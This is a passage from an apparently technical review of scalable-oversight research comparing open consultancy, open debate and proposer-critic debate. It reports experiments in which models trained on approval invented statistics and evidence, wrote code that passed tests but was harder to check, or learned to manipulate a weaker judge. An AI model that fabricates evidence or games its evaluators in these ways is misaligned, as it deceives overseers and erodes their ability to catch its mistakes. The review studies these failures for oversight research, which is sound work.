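so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. The model o3 came out at 110.7, Claude Sonnet 4 at 12.9, GPT-4o at $-35.3$ and Gemini 2.0 Flash at $-88.3$. They then split each model into two players, one for the debates in which it defended its belief and one for the debates in which it argued against it. All four models had higher ratings when they defended their beliefs, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash fell especially sharply when they argued against them. In consultancy, too, models won more often with the stance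 they believed, whether they had picked it or the experimenters had assigned it.

Carro and colleagues take this as support for the premise of debate that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. I don't think it supports that premise much. The judge is a chat model trained in much the same way as the debaters, so it probably shares many of their views about bribes and broken promises. If the judge already agrees with a debater's belief, the debater will win more often when defending it, even if its arguments are no better. The judge also tended to pick the same stance on a question whoever was arguing for it. On average, its verdicts on a question agreed 78% of the time across consultancies, 86% across sequential debates and 85% across simultaneous ones, where the lowest possible figure is 50%. Carro and colleagues also infer that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial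 part.

Their last finding fits this explanation. A stronger model, GPT-5-chat, compared pairs of arguments that one model had written on the same question, one for its belief and one against, without knowing which was which. It rated the arguments against belief as more relevant, clearer and better supported by evidence ($p < 0.0001$ for each), and as slightly more aggressive. The higher-rated arguments therefore tended to lose, which is odd if the judge was going by the arguments. Carro and colleagues suggest that lying takes effort and produces more elaborate stories, as it does in people, though they doubt how far the comparison applies to AI systems. Another possible reason is that the less popular side of an easy moral question needs more arguing.

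The sequential debates were open debates as defined above, since one model picked its stance and spoke first, and the other took the opposite stance and replied. The judge favored the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, by margins far larger than chance would explain. The model that chose its answer was therefore at a disadvantage, and training on this format would reward the antagonist partly for speaking last.

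### Training on human approval

In Carro's experiment, the models learned about the judge from a description. Training gives a model much more information, because every reward is evidence of what the judge accepts. The best-known experiment on this is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), which was widely read as showing that models trained on approval become more convincing without becoming more correct. Its question-answering setup was close to open consultancy. Wen and colleagues gave Llama 2, a small open model, two possible answers to a question about a QuALITY story. The model chose one and argued for it, and a reward model scored the result. They tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of arguments about such stories and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. They also trained a coding model,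 which earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

Paid evaluators then checked the outputs from before and after training. The 35 who checked the story questions could read the story but had only three minutes per question, and the ten programmers had ten minutes per program.

| Measure, before and after training | Stories, task-specific reward | Stories, general reward | Programming |
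|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval of the outputs | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts overall | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Training barely changed correctness in any of the three settings. Before training, the story model already made up evidence, but clumsily, and it sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After training, it stuck to its answer and backed it with invented statistics that people found persuasive. The trained coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and passed the tests people thought to write.

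Later work has undercut the story results. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, set out to build on the experiment and found problems in its code. The training software cut each story off after a few hundred tokens, though the stories average about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that the remaining text was not enough to answer the question. The code also left the story out of the reward model's input. When the three researchers reran the original training, the model ended up giving the same letter, always A or always B, about 98% of the time. It was guessing and then writing the best case it could for the guess, which hardly counts as choosing an answer.

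Chandna and colleagues then corrected the one setting of the three that used a general reward model. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read a whole story, had the model reason before answering, and gave the full text to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original model had stayed near 50%. When they kept the new model but cut the stories short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The original paper's first author told them that the reward model lacked the story on purpose, because the human judges in the 2024 debate study had lacked it too. They reply that those judges had other sources of information. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, and they do not dispute that training on approval can teach models to mislead.

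This weakens the earlier evidence that training on approval makes wrong answers more convincing. People did approve more wrong answers, but those answers came from a model that mostly lacked access to the right answer during training. The corrected run doesn't settle the matter for open consultancy either, because its judge had read the story. Neither version tests the case in which only the model has read the story.

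### Picking whatever the judge likes best

A 2026 post by Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, measures more directly which answers a judge favors. Instead of training a model with reinforcement learning, the team used best-of-$n$ sampling, a stand-in that takes less compute. The model writes many answers, and the one the judge scores highest is kept. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with its private reasoning turned off, wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 hard problems, which covered programming, formal proofs in the Lean language, and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The judge was a weaker open model from Alibaba's Qwen family, and its score was the probability it gave to the word "yes" when asked whether a solution was right.

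Drawing $n$ solutions with replacement from a pool of $N$ and keeping the best selects the one ranked $r$ from the bottom with probability

$$\left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, the judge's favorite is chosen 2% of the time at $n=1$, 18% at $n=10$ and 33% at $n=20$. The larger $n$ is, the more the choice depends on the judge's preferences, and the team could check whether the chosen solutions were also correct more often.

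Only the proposer chose which answer to defend, since it could write any solution. The critic's prompt required it to attack that solution and forbade it to concede, even if the solution was right. This makes the protocol an open debate without a fixed list of answers, and the version without a critic is close to open consultancy.

Without a critic, the results depended on the task. On the grid puzzles, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points as selection got stronger. On the programming problems, the proposer's win rate rose and its accuracy fell. Roger's condition, that the judge finds correct answers more convincing than incorrect ones, held on the puzzles. It failed on the programming problems, where the judge found incorrect answers more convincing among the solutions it rated highest. The programming result rests on ten problems, so I wouldn't put much weight on it. But it shows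 that the condition can fail with fairly recent models, and that a judge that is reliable on one task can be unreliable on another.

Adding a critic lowered the win rate and raised accuracy on programming and on Lean. A further round, in which the proposer replied to the critic, helped on programming and the puzzles but hurt on Lean. The team also gave the proposer extra thinking tokens to check that the gains did not come merely from more text. The gains remained on programming and the puzzles, but on Lean the extra thinking helped more than the debate did.

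Selecting the strongest critiques made almost no difference to accuracy. In a follow-up comment, one reader reported that extra critiques helped much more when their effects on the judge's score were averaged than when only the most damaging one was used. This may be because much of the judge's error is noise, or because the problems were too easy for a stronger critic to matter. The debaters' side of the tree cost around $500 a question, which explains the small sample.

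Roger had considered a similar experiment in the comments on the DeepMind study. The experimenter would sample eight arguments for each of two answers and submit the one the judge found most convincing. He thought this somewhat interesting but unrealistic, because it in effect gives the consultant a perfect model of the judge, and much of his case for open consultancy rests on the consultant not having one. For the same reason, Arcadia's result shows what the judge rewards. Sonnet 4.6 never picked a solution with the judge in mind, because the sampling procedure selected one afterwards.

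### The experiment Roger asked for

Roger most wanted someone to train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and see whether it eventually argues for answers it thinks are wrong because they are easier to argue for, or sticks to what it thinks is true. He thought adding a small reward for bad answers would make the experiment even better. A consultant that starts out honest might stay honest only because nothing pushes it to change, and the added reward would show whether rewarding persuasion really favors the truth or the experimenter just got lucky. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that they hoped to study versions of this in their next project.

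As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published this experiment. The closest work is still DeepMind's 2026 training study, in which Kenton and colleagues saw a lone model's accuracy rise and then fall as it learned to manipulate the judge. That fall does not answer Roger's question, because a model that gives more wrong answers late in training may know they are wrong, or may have stopped working out the problems because an authoritative tone earns the same reward for less effort. Their test in which the model learned to ignore an instruction to be wrong resembles Roger's second version, except that the bad motive came from the prompt and not from the reward.

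Kenton and colleagues also describe parallel work by Wells and colleagues, who trained a Qwen model in a similar setup on easier mathematics problems. The solver became more accurate, while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The two experiments are hard to compare because the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training.

*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, October 2026) trained models purely to persuade but assigned the side they argued. It used records of criminal trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen model played the prosecutor and always argued for conviction from a fixed list of evidence. A larger one played the juror and, after each of three turns, reported how likely it was to convict. The prosecutor's reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small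 bonus for correct formatting. Against a juror who started at 10%, the smaller of the two main prosecutor models raised the probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. The number of pieces of evidence it invented per trial also rose, from about one to more than six.

The prosecutor couldn't choose its side, and the judge was the larger model, which is the reverse of the usual oversight problem. Wei and colleagues then tested whether the prosecutor knew it was making things up, which is useful for Roger's question. They asked it whether each of its invented claims was true, given the evidence. They asked once with only the case in front of it, and once in the middle of the trial, as the prosecutor, when the prompt required it to answer truthfully for the court record.

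As training went on, the fabrications became easier for a given version of the model to spot, but later versions were worse at spotting a given fabrication. All versions were worse at spotting fabrications when acting as prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that some of the fabrication is deception and some is failure to notice that the evidence doesn't support the claim.

That complicates the experiment Roger had in mind, which assumes that a trained consultant still has an opinion separate from the case it is making. If training to persuade also weakens the model's ability to tell what is true, it could defend false answers without thinking them false. These are small models, and a larger one may be better at keeping its opinion separate from its case. Still, anyone who runs the experiment would need to record which side the consultant picks and, throughout training, ask for its own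 answer outside the consultancy.

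## How accurate judges are when the model chooses

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues recorded a model's own answers outside the consultancy, then measured how often a weaker judge accepted those answers after the model had argued for them. The models are long out of date, so the exact rates are mostly of historical interest. But the study was the first direct comparison of open consultancy with open debate, and later experiments with open protocols start from its design. Kenton and colleagues note that Bowman and colleagues had tested something close to open consultancy in 2022, when non-experts used a model to try to match experts' answers.

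### Open protocols made from assigned transcripts

The study covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. Every question had two possible answers, one of them correct. Where the original test offered more options, the researchers kept the correct one and picked one of the others at random. They sorted the tasks into three types by what the judge lacked.

| Task type | Tasks | What the judge lacked | Strong model's own answer correct |
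|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | QuALITY stories; BoolQ, questions about Wikipedia articles; GPQA science questions with an expert's explanation attached | The text | 88% |
| Closed | MMLU, school and college subjects; TruthfulQA, questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods; PrOntoQA, logic puzzles; GSM8K, school mathematics; GPQA without the explanation | Only the strong model's ability | 84% |
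| Multimodal | MMMU, college questions with images | Nothing | 71% |

The strong model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, played the consultant and both debaters. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Of these judges, only Gemini 1.5 Pro could read images, so it was both judge and consultant on the multimodal task, and that result is little evidence of how weak judges perform.

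Each consultancy and debate lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per turn. The models reasoned privately before each turn and showed the judge only their arguments. In debate, both models wrote at the same time, and for each turn the strong model wrote four drafts and picked the one it found most persuasive.

Kenton and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly, with the article on extractive tasks, and matched its answers to existing transcripts, so no model chose a side inside either protocol. They had already run two consultancies on every question, one for each answer, and kept only the one that defended Gemini's answer. If Gemini read the ship story and answered that the crew was about to mutiny, they would keep the mutiny consultancy and count it as a wrong choice. A debate already contains both sides, so for open debate they kept every transcript and labelled the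 debater defending Gemini's answer as the protagonist.

This saved a lot of computing in a study that already needed about five million model calls, but it affects what the results mean. The researchers had told the consultant in its prompt that they would assign it an answer, and that winning mattered more than absolute honesty. They had told the judge that the consultant might be arguing for the correct or the incorrect answer. The judge therefore had no reason to treat the consultant's side as evidence, whereas somebody who asks a chatbot a question knows that the chatbot picked its own answer. The acceptance rates in this study are probably lower than they would be with a judge who knew that the model chose. However, the setup is close to what Roger recommended for training, where he wanted the judge to score each argument as if a coin flip had picked the side.

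### Right choices and wrong choices

Judges sided with the strong model's choice at least as often in open consultancy as in open debate on every task. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the consultant can persuade the judge more easily because no equally strong model argues against it. On extractive tasks this made the judges more accurate in open consultancy than in open debate. On closed and multimodal tasks the strongest judge was about equally accurate in both, while the weaker judges were less accurate in debate.

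Judges' accuracy depended on whether the strong model had chosen the correct answer. In open consultancy, judges were very accurate when its choice was right and very inaccurate when it was wrong. Kenton and colleagues describe the judge as equally convinced either way. In open debate, judges also did better when the choice was right, but the gap was smaller because they accepted somewhat fewer right choices than in consultancy and rejected many more wrong ones.

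The researchers consider the second difference more important, since the purpose of oversight is to notice when the stronger model is mistaken. They show these rates in charts with 95% confidence intervals but give no figures in the text. The wrong-choice rates are also based on few questions, so the direction of the difference is more reliable than its size.

Kenton and colleagues also compared open consultancy with the assigned version. When the consultant defended a true answer, judges were about equally accurate in both. When it defended a false one, they were less accurate in open consultancy. The transcripts come from the same pool and the judge had the same instructions, so the difference comes from which questions count. An assigned consultant defends a false answer on every question, including those where the falsehood is easy to see, while an open consultant does so only on questions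 the strong model itself got wrong. Kenton and colleagues think these questions are harder than average, so the judge is more likely to get them wrong too.

Suppose the question is whether a coin dropped from a tall building could kill someone on the pavement. The correct answer is no. A strong model that would answer correctly may argue poorly when assigned to defend "yes", and a judge who knows the correct answer will reject the argument. But if the strong model would itself choose "yes", the weaker judge probably shares the mistake and will accept even a short argument for it.

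The consultant's sincerity may also contribute. Gemini's developers had trained it to be honest, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this may handicap a model assigned to argue for something it considers false. A model defending its own mistake has no such handicap. Carro and colleagues later found that models won more often when they defended a stance they already held, which fits this explanation, although their judge may have shared the stance. The filtering can't separate the effect of sincerity from that of difficulty, because the model sincerely defends falsehoods on exactly the questions it finds hard.

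On either explanation, assigned consultancy makes judges look better at catching a model's real mistakes than they are. The earlier estimate, based on the human consultancies of 2023, was that the judge improves on the model only if the model is right on less than about 83% of questions. That estimate assumed that judges accept 40% of false answers, as they did when a coin flip decided which answer the consultant defended. If judges accepted 60% of the model's sincere mistakes, the threshold would fall to about 77%. The 60% is a guess, but any rate above 40% would lower the threshold.

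### A mistake in the filter

The first version of the study reported lower accuracy for open consultancy. Roger compared its charts and noticed that, on closed tasks, judges in open consultancy were about as accurate as the same judges answering alone. This was surprising because a weak judge who accepted every answer the consultant picked would have been as accurate as Gemini 1.5 Pro. Roger said he hadn't checked carefully, but suggested that the judges were understandably suspicious of the consultant and that this cancelled most of the benefit of its advice.

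His comment led the researchers to check their code, and they found a bug. The code had used the judge model's direct answer instead of the consultant's to decide which consultancy to keep. The same error affected which debater they labelled as the protagonist. In the first version, the "open consultant" was therefore defending whatever the judge would have answered on its own. If the judge would have said that the captain feared a mutiny, it read an argument for that answer, so it's no surprise that it didn't change its answer.

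Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a weak judge alone answers 65% of closed questions correctly, the strong model answers 84% correctly, and the judge accepts 95% of what any consultant tells her, true or false. With the faulty filter, the consultant defends the true answer on 65% of questions, and her accuracy is

$$0.65 \times 0.95 + 0.35 \times 0.05 = 63.5\%.$$

With the correct filter it is

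$$0.84 \times 0.95 + 0.16 \times 0.05 = 80.6\%.$$

The judge behaves in the same way in both cases. The 17 points come entirely from which transcripts the researchers counted.

| | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| Whose direct answer set the consultant's side | The judge's | The strong model's |
| Weak judges in open consultancy on closed tasks | About as accurate as the judge alone | About as accurate as the strong model alone |
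| Weak judges in open debate on closed tasks, compared with open consultancy | About equal | Less accurate |
| Accuracy in debate | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| How often the protagonist wins | Slightly lower | Slightly higher |

Every debate stayed in the data, so accuracy in debate didn't change. Moving the protagonist label from one debater to the other changes who counts as the winner, but not whether the judge picked the true answer. Open debate in this study therefore has the same accuracy as assigned debate, apart from how the researchers treated a few invalid verdicts. Roger wondered what open debate was supposed to add. In this study, it lets the researchers compare debates where the model chose the right answer with debates where it chose the wrong one.

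In the preprint, Kenton and colleagues describe accuracy on closed and multimodal tasks as roughly equal in the two protocols. In the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, they limit this claim to the strongest judge and add that the weaker judges did worse in debate. They also add the three rates at which the strong model chose correctly and the comparison with assigned consultancy. In both versions, they conclude that judges do slightly better in consultancy than in debate when the model has chosen correctly, and much worse when it hasn't.

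The correction made open consultancy look better as a way of getting answers, but it also made the judge's contribution look smaller. If she accepts right and wrong choices at the same rate $r$, and the model chooses correctly on a share $a$ of questions, her accuracy is $ar + (1-a)(1-r)$. This equals $a$ only if $r = 1$ or the model is right exactly half the time. The researchers found that weak judges were roughly as accurate as the strong model itself, and that judges were about equally convinced by right and wrong choices. Together, these findings mean that the weak judges accepted almost every choice. Both findings are approximate, so an acceptance rate of 95% would also fit, but a judge who accepts 95% of all choices does little checking, and her high accuracy comes mostly from the consultant's.

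This also changes how to read Roger's explanation, because the judges in the first version only seemed too suspicious. Once the researchers had corrected the filter, the weak judges trusted the consultant nearly as much as if they had followed Roger's advice to accept its answer without a verdict.

### How the two kinds of question add up

A judge can catch more mistakes in open debate than in open consultancy and still be less accurate overall, because the strong model is right on most questions. In the formula from the first section, $a\,h + (1-a)(1-d)$, the first term counts the right choices that the judge accepts and the second counts the wrong choices that she rejects. In an invented example with rates that follow the pattern in the study, a judge accepts 95% of right choices and 90% of wrong ones in open consultancy, compared with 85% of right choices and 60% of wrong ones in open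 debate. She therefore rejects four times as many mistakes in open debate.

| Share of questions on which the model chooses correctly | Open consultancy | Open debate | The model's choice with no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 84.8% | 79.6% | 88% |
| 84% | 81.4% | 77.8% | 84% |
| 75% | 73.8% | 73.8% | 75% |
| 71% | 70.4% | 72.0% | 71% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 62.5% | 50% |

When the strong model is right 88% of the time, as on the extractive tasks, judges are about five points more accurate under open consultancy than under open debate. For every hundred questions, the debate judge rejects about 3.6 more wrong answers than the consultancy judge, but also 8.8 more right ones. The two protocols are equally accurate when the model is right 75% of the time. Below that, debate is more accurate, and its lead reaches ten points at 50%. With the same two judges, which protocol is better therefore depends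 only on how often the strong model is right.

In general, debate is as accurate as open consultancy when the points it gains on wrong choices, divided by the points it loses on right ones, equal $a/(1-a)$. The strong model's actual rates give a ratio of about 7 for extractive tasks, 5 for closed tasks and 2.4 for the multimodal task. Debate therefore has to gain about seven points on wrong choices for each point it loses on right ones in extractive tasks, which may be part of why open consultancy had its clearest lead there. The strongest judge was about equally accurate in both protocols on closed tasks, so her gain was presumably close to five points for each one lost.

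The table holds the acceptance rates fixed while the model's accuracy changes, which is a simplification. A model that gets half the questions wrong is probably answering harder questions, and the judge would probably do worse on those too. An overseer who knew how often the model was right could choose the protocol accordingly, but an overseer who needs scalable oversight often won't know that.

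The last column shows that the judge may not improve on the model's own choice under either protocol. In this example, the verdict after a debate is more accurate than the model's choice only when the model is right less than about 73% of the time. For open consultancy, the threshold is 67%. Someone who wants the most accurate answers from a model with a good record would do better to accept its answers without hearing the argument, as Roger proposed for a trained consultant.

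### What the rates mean for training

Accuracy may also be the wrong measure if the judge's verdict will be used as a reward. In the invented example, a right choice earns the protagonist an average reward of 0.95 in open consultancy, and a wrong choice earns it 0.90. In open debate the averages are 0.85 and 0.60, so the reward separates right choices from wrong ones much more sharply. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the signal from a weak judge in open debate is less likely to amplify a model's mistakes.

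That conclusion is reasonable, but the two averages come from different questions, while training works on the choice between two answers to the same question. Suppose the protagonist in an open debate chooses the wrong answer and wins 60% of the time. If it had chosen the true answer, the same two copies of the model would have argued the same two sides, and the protagonist would have won the other 40%. The reward would therefore favour the mistake on average. For training to push the model away from a wrong answer, the judge has to reject that answer in more than half of repeated debates on the question. A drop in acceptance of wrong answers from 90% to 60% is a large improvement, but it may still be too small on many questions. It would help on questions where the wrong protagonist wins less than half the time, and an average of 60% probably includes some of these.

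Consultancy has no such shortcut because, as Khan points out, a judge who hears only one side may be convinced of either. On a question where she accepts the model's mistake 90% of the time, she might accept the truth 95% of the time or only 80%, and the model would be rewarded for switching to the truth only in the first case. The study did produce the data for this comparison, since the researchers ran a consultancy for each side of every question, including those the strong model got wrong. But their charts group the results by whether the model chose correctly, so they don't show how often the judge accepted the truth on questions where the model chose a falsehood.

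Kenton and colleagues had five versions of the debater, from Gemma 7B up to Gemini 1.5 Pro with the four-draft selection, argue against each other in 512 single-round debates judged by Gemini 1.5 Pro. They gave each version one rating for defending the true answer and another for defending the false one, and all five had a higher rating with the true answer. A debater trained to win would therefore usually do better by choosing the true answer, at least with this judge. The advantage was larger on closed tasks, where the judge could check more on its own. Khan and colleagues, who used only QuALITY for their main results, had found that the advantage clearly grew as debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues found a slight rise on extractive tasks and no clear trend on closed ones.

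### What judges did with the debates

The open debates are the assigned debates with a label added, so the study's comparisons of debate with the judge answering alone apply to both. On extractive tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B was more accurate after a debate than when answering alone without the article. But all of them were most accurate when they read the article, which suggests that even a weak judge loses some accuracy when debaters select the evidence.

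On closed tasks, GPT-3.5 was slightly more accurate after a debate than alone ($p = 0.037$). For Gemini 1.0 Pro the difference was not significant ($p = 0.1$). Gemma 7B was more accurate alone, as was Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. The researchers consider GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the most informative cases, because Gemma was probably too weak to follow the debates and Gemini 1.5 Pro had no stronger model to learn from.

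This makes the corrected open consultancy result more striking. On closed tasks, a weak judge who listened to one consultant nearly always agreed with it, and was about as accurate as the strong model. She was less accurate after a debate between two copies of the same model. Consultancy did better here because the consultant was right on 84% of questions. If the model had often been wrong, or wrong on purpose, agreeing with it so readily would have hurt her accuracy as much as it helped here.

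Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates to find out why the strongest judge had reached the wrong verdict. Twelve came from the logic puzzles, and in eleven of those the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often correctly identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge failed to use this. The other twelve came from TruthfulQA. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the debater with the false answer read it in a way that suited its side. In two, the debater with the true answer clearly debated poorly. One involved a logical error, and one required outside information that nobody could verify. In the last two, the judge was inattentive and the winning debater got it to focus on only part of the question.

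These cases help explain why a debate can reduce accuracy when the protagonist is right. The antagonist has to argue against a true answer, and it can raise an ambiguity or a distraction that a lone consultant would never have mentioned. The cases also suggest that the judge is responsible for part of the shortfall. Even when a debater points out a real flaw, as the theory of debate requires, the protocol fails if the judge can't follow the point.

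The researchers tried several ways to make the judge more accurate, with little success. One round of argument worked about as well as three. Showing the judge six worked examples made no consistent difference, and asking it to reason step by step before deciding either made no difference or made it less accurate. The researchers suspect that a weak judge that reasons for itself pays less attention to better reasoning from the debaters. They also suspect that judging debates is unfamiliar to models trained mostly to answer questions, and suggest training judges on the task.

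These results come from models that had not been trained in any of these protocols, and the judge was also a model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studies whether people accept a lone model's mistakes as readily, by giving participants open consultancy either alone or with a simple intervention added. Researchers can more easily change the rule that forces the antagonist to oppose the other debater's answer. Kenton and colleagues proposed a debate in which both debaters choose freely and may defend the same answer, which they expected might improve judge accuracy further. Elasky and colleagues later dropped the forced opposition for the same reason, so a critic no longer has to argue against an answer it believes is right.

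## Debates in which the critic may agree

In an open debate the antagonist objects no matter what the protagonist says, so the judge learns nothing from the mere fact that it objects. If the antagonist may agree instead, its choice to object or not becomes evidence.

Free choice also makes the judge's task harder. When two debaters defend opposite answers to a two-way question, exactly one of them is right and she only has to pick. Models that choose freely can both be right or both be wrong, so she has to be willing to reject everything in front of her. In proposer-critic debate, one model (the proposer) writes a solution and the other (the critic) reads it and declares that it agrees or disagrees. The judge then rules on the solution, and each model can win or lose:

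| | Critic agrees | Critic disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Solution is right | Both win | Proposer wins, critic loses |
| Solution is wrong | Both lose | Critic wins, proposer loses |

When the critic endorses a wrong solution, neither debater gives the judge a reason to reject it, so she has to find one herself.

### Both sides wrong

Elasky and Nakasako tested such designs in February 2026, with mostly negative results. They paired GPT-5-mini as debater with GPT-5-nano as judge, and Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-4B. The tasks were abstract grid puzzles from ARC-AGI and Python programming problems from BigCodeBench+, their own repaired version of a public benchmark. In one format, two proposers each wrote a solution and then argued. In the other, a critic responded to a single proposer. Each format had a matching consultancy, with the same number of solutions but no interaction, and a version in which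 the judge saw the solutions but no speeches.

The experiments covered sixteen conditions, combining two tasks, two model families, two formats and two ways of choosing speeches. Verdicts were less accurate under debate than under consultancy in eleven conditions, equally accurate in four and more accurate in one. When the judge saw only the solutions, verdicts were at least as accurate as under either protocol in nearly every condition, so the speeches did not measurably improve accuracy.

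The worst results came from programming with two GPT-5-mini proposers. The judge endorsed wrong solutions 30% of the time when it saw only the solutions, 39% after consultancy and 90% after debate. When both proposers were wrong, its verdicts were right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave on the solutions alone, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. Elasky and Nakasako think a judge watching two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

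Debate's one win over consultancy came with best-of-4 selection of speeches. On ARC-AGI with one proposer and GPT-5-mini, selection raised the judge's accuracy after debate from 72.6% to 80.1%, while accuracy after consultancy fell from 78.0% to 75.0%. Selection also helped debate on ARC-AGI with the Qwen models, but not enough to overtake consultancy. On programming with one proposer, selection slightly favored consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako take the results as a hint that reinforcement learning might help debate more than consultancy, but they call this speculative, partly because choosing among speeches doesn't change the solution.

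Elasky and colleagues soon revised their explanation of the false endorsements. In an appendix to their May paper, they blame the benchmark. Before February they had found 171 tasks with broken tests and 208 with ambiguous instructions, and a fuller audit of the original 1,140 tasks flagged 646. One task calls for a series covering a range of dates, including both endpoints. January 1 to 10 should therefore give ten entries, but the test accepted only nine. Both debaters wrote programs that returned ten, and the judge was marked wrong for accepting them. A debater can truthfully defend such a program, and a judge who follows the argument will endorse it more often than one who hears less about it.

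Some of the "both wrong" solutions were therefore probably right. But bad tests can't explain all of debate's losses. Only eight of the sixteen conditions involved programming, so debate must have lost in at least three of the ARC-AGI conditions, where a solution is correct if it matches the target grid and wrong otherwise.

### One proposer and one critic

For the May paper, Elasky, Nakasako and Naman Goyal changed several things at once. They dropped the format with two proposers, because debaters whose reward depends only on their own solutions have no reason to engage with each other. They replaced BigCodeBench+ with 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+, and ARC-AGI with the harder ARC-AGI-2, which has 120 puzzles. They also used mostly stronger models and measured macro-F1 instead of accuracy.

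The F1 score for a verdict combines precision $P$, how often the verdict is right when the judge gives it, with recall $R$, the share of cases deserving the verdict that receive it:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". If a proposer is right 60.8% of the time, a judge who accepts every answer has an accuracy of 60.8%. That looks respectable, but the judge's F1 is 0.756 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.378. Macro-F1 therefore penalizes a judge for simply agreeing, which is the usual failure in consultancy.

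In the open consultancy baseline, the proposer defended its solution over two rounds. In debate, the critic first declared its stance, and then both models spoke at the same time for two rounds. Neither could change sides. The judge saw the whole problem, so its only disadvantage was lower ability. Elasky and colleagues normally used the same solution in every format, so that any difference in results came from the speeches.

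| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Wrong solutions accepted, as a share of all questions: consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% |
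| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) | 13.5% → 13.5% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) | 13.3% → 14.9% |

In the three pairings that gained from debate, the judge accepted wrong solutions on 7.3 to 10.0 fewer questions per hundred than after consultancy. Because most solutions were correct, the drop was larger as a share of the wrong ones. Gemini 3 Flash accepted roughly half of the wrong solutions after consultancy and a little over a fifth after debate. Judges rejected correct solutions at nearly the same rate under both protocols.

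Opus 4.5 behaved differently from the other two judges. When it saw only the solution, it tended to reject correct grids that it couldn't derive itself. Adding the critic's opening raised its acceptance rate for correct solutions by 33 percentage points.

Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's initial stance and the reasons for it. Elasky and colleagues also ran a shorter debate in which the judge saw only these and the solution. On the pairings that gained from debate, the judge gave the same verdict in both versions on 94% to 99% of questions. With the Gemini models, the short version cost about 13 cents a puzzle, compared with 49 cents for the full debate.

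A debate uses more computation than a consultancy, so one experiment tested whether a second consultant would do as well as a critic. Two consultants independently wrote and defended their own solutions to the programming problems. With the larger Qwen pair, macro-F1 rose by 2.1 points, which could be chance ($p = 0.24$). With the smaller pair, it fell by 5.6 points ($p = 0.003$). The experiment hasn't been run on the puzzles.

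### When the critic helps

Elasky and colleagues propose that a debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

The critic's advantage is the macro-F1 of its agree-or-disagree stances minus that of a judge who saw only the solution. The critic was ahead on the three pairings that gained from debate, slightly behind on gpt-oss, and 0.7 points ahead on the smaller Qwen pair. A more obvious predictor, whether debaters are better at checking solutions than at producing them, did not separate the pairings that gained from those that didn't. Every debater was better at checking, solving 60% to 74% of the problems but classifying 76% to 91% of solutions correctly.

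As a test of whether judges checked the critic's claims, Claude Opus read transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict and recorded whether the judge had done its own checking. In the pairings that gained, the judge had done so in 91% to 100% of the debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of full debates and 16% of short ones. Having a critic seems to have made it check less. No person has verified these ratings, so the large contrasts are more reliable than the exact rates.

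Two transcripts show judges responding differently to a correct criticism. One problem asked for a program that builds a tree with $n$ nodes whose subtree sizes add up to a given total. The smallest possible total is $2n-1$, but the proposer's program rejected only totals below $n$. Without a critic, the Qwen3.5-35B judge reran the sample inputs and approved the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge rederived the minimum, built a test that neither debater had run, and found that the program failed. On another problem, the program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct output was 1. The critic raised this input, but the gpt-oss judge replied that the program had a special case for 0, which it did not, and approved it with 99% confidence.

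Both conditions held in three pairings and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether each one is necessary. Five pairings is also a small sample, and the judges in the two puzzle pairings could solve a much smaller share of problems by themselves (12.5% and 28.8%) than the judges in the code pairings (52% or more).

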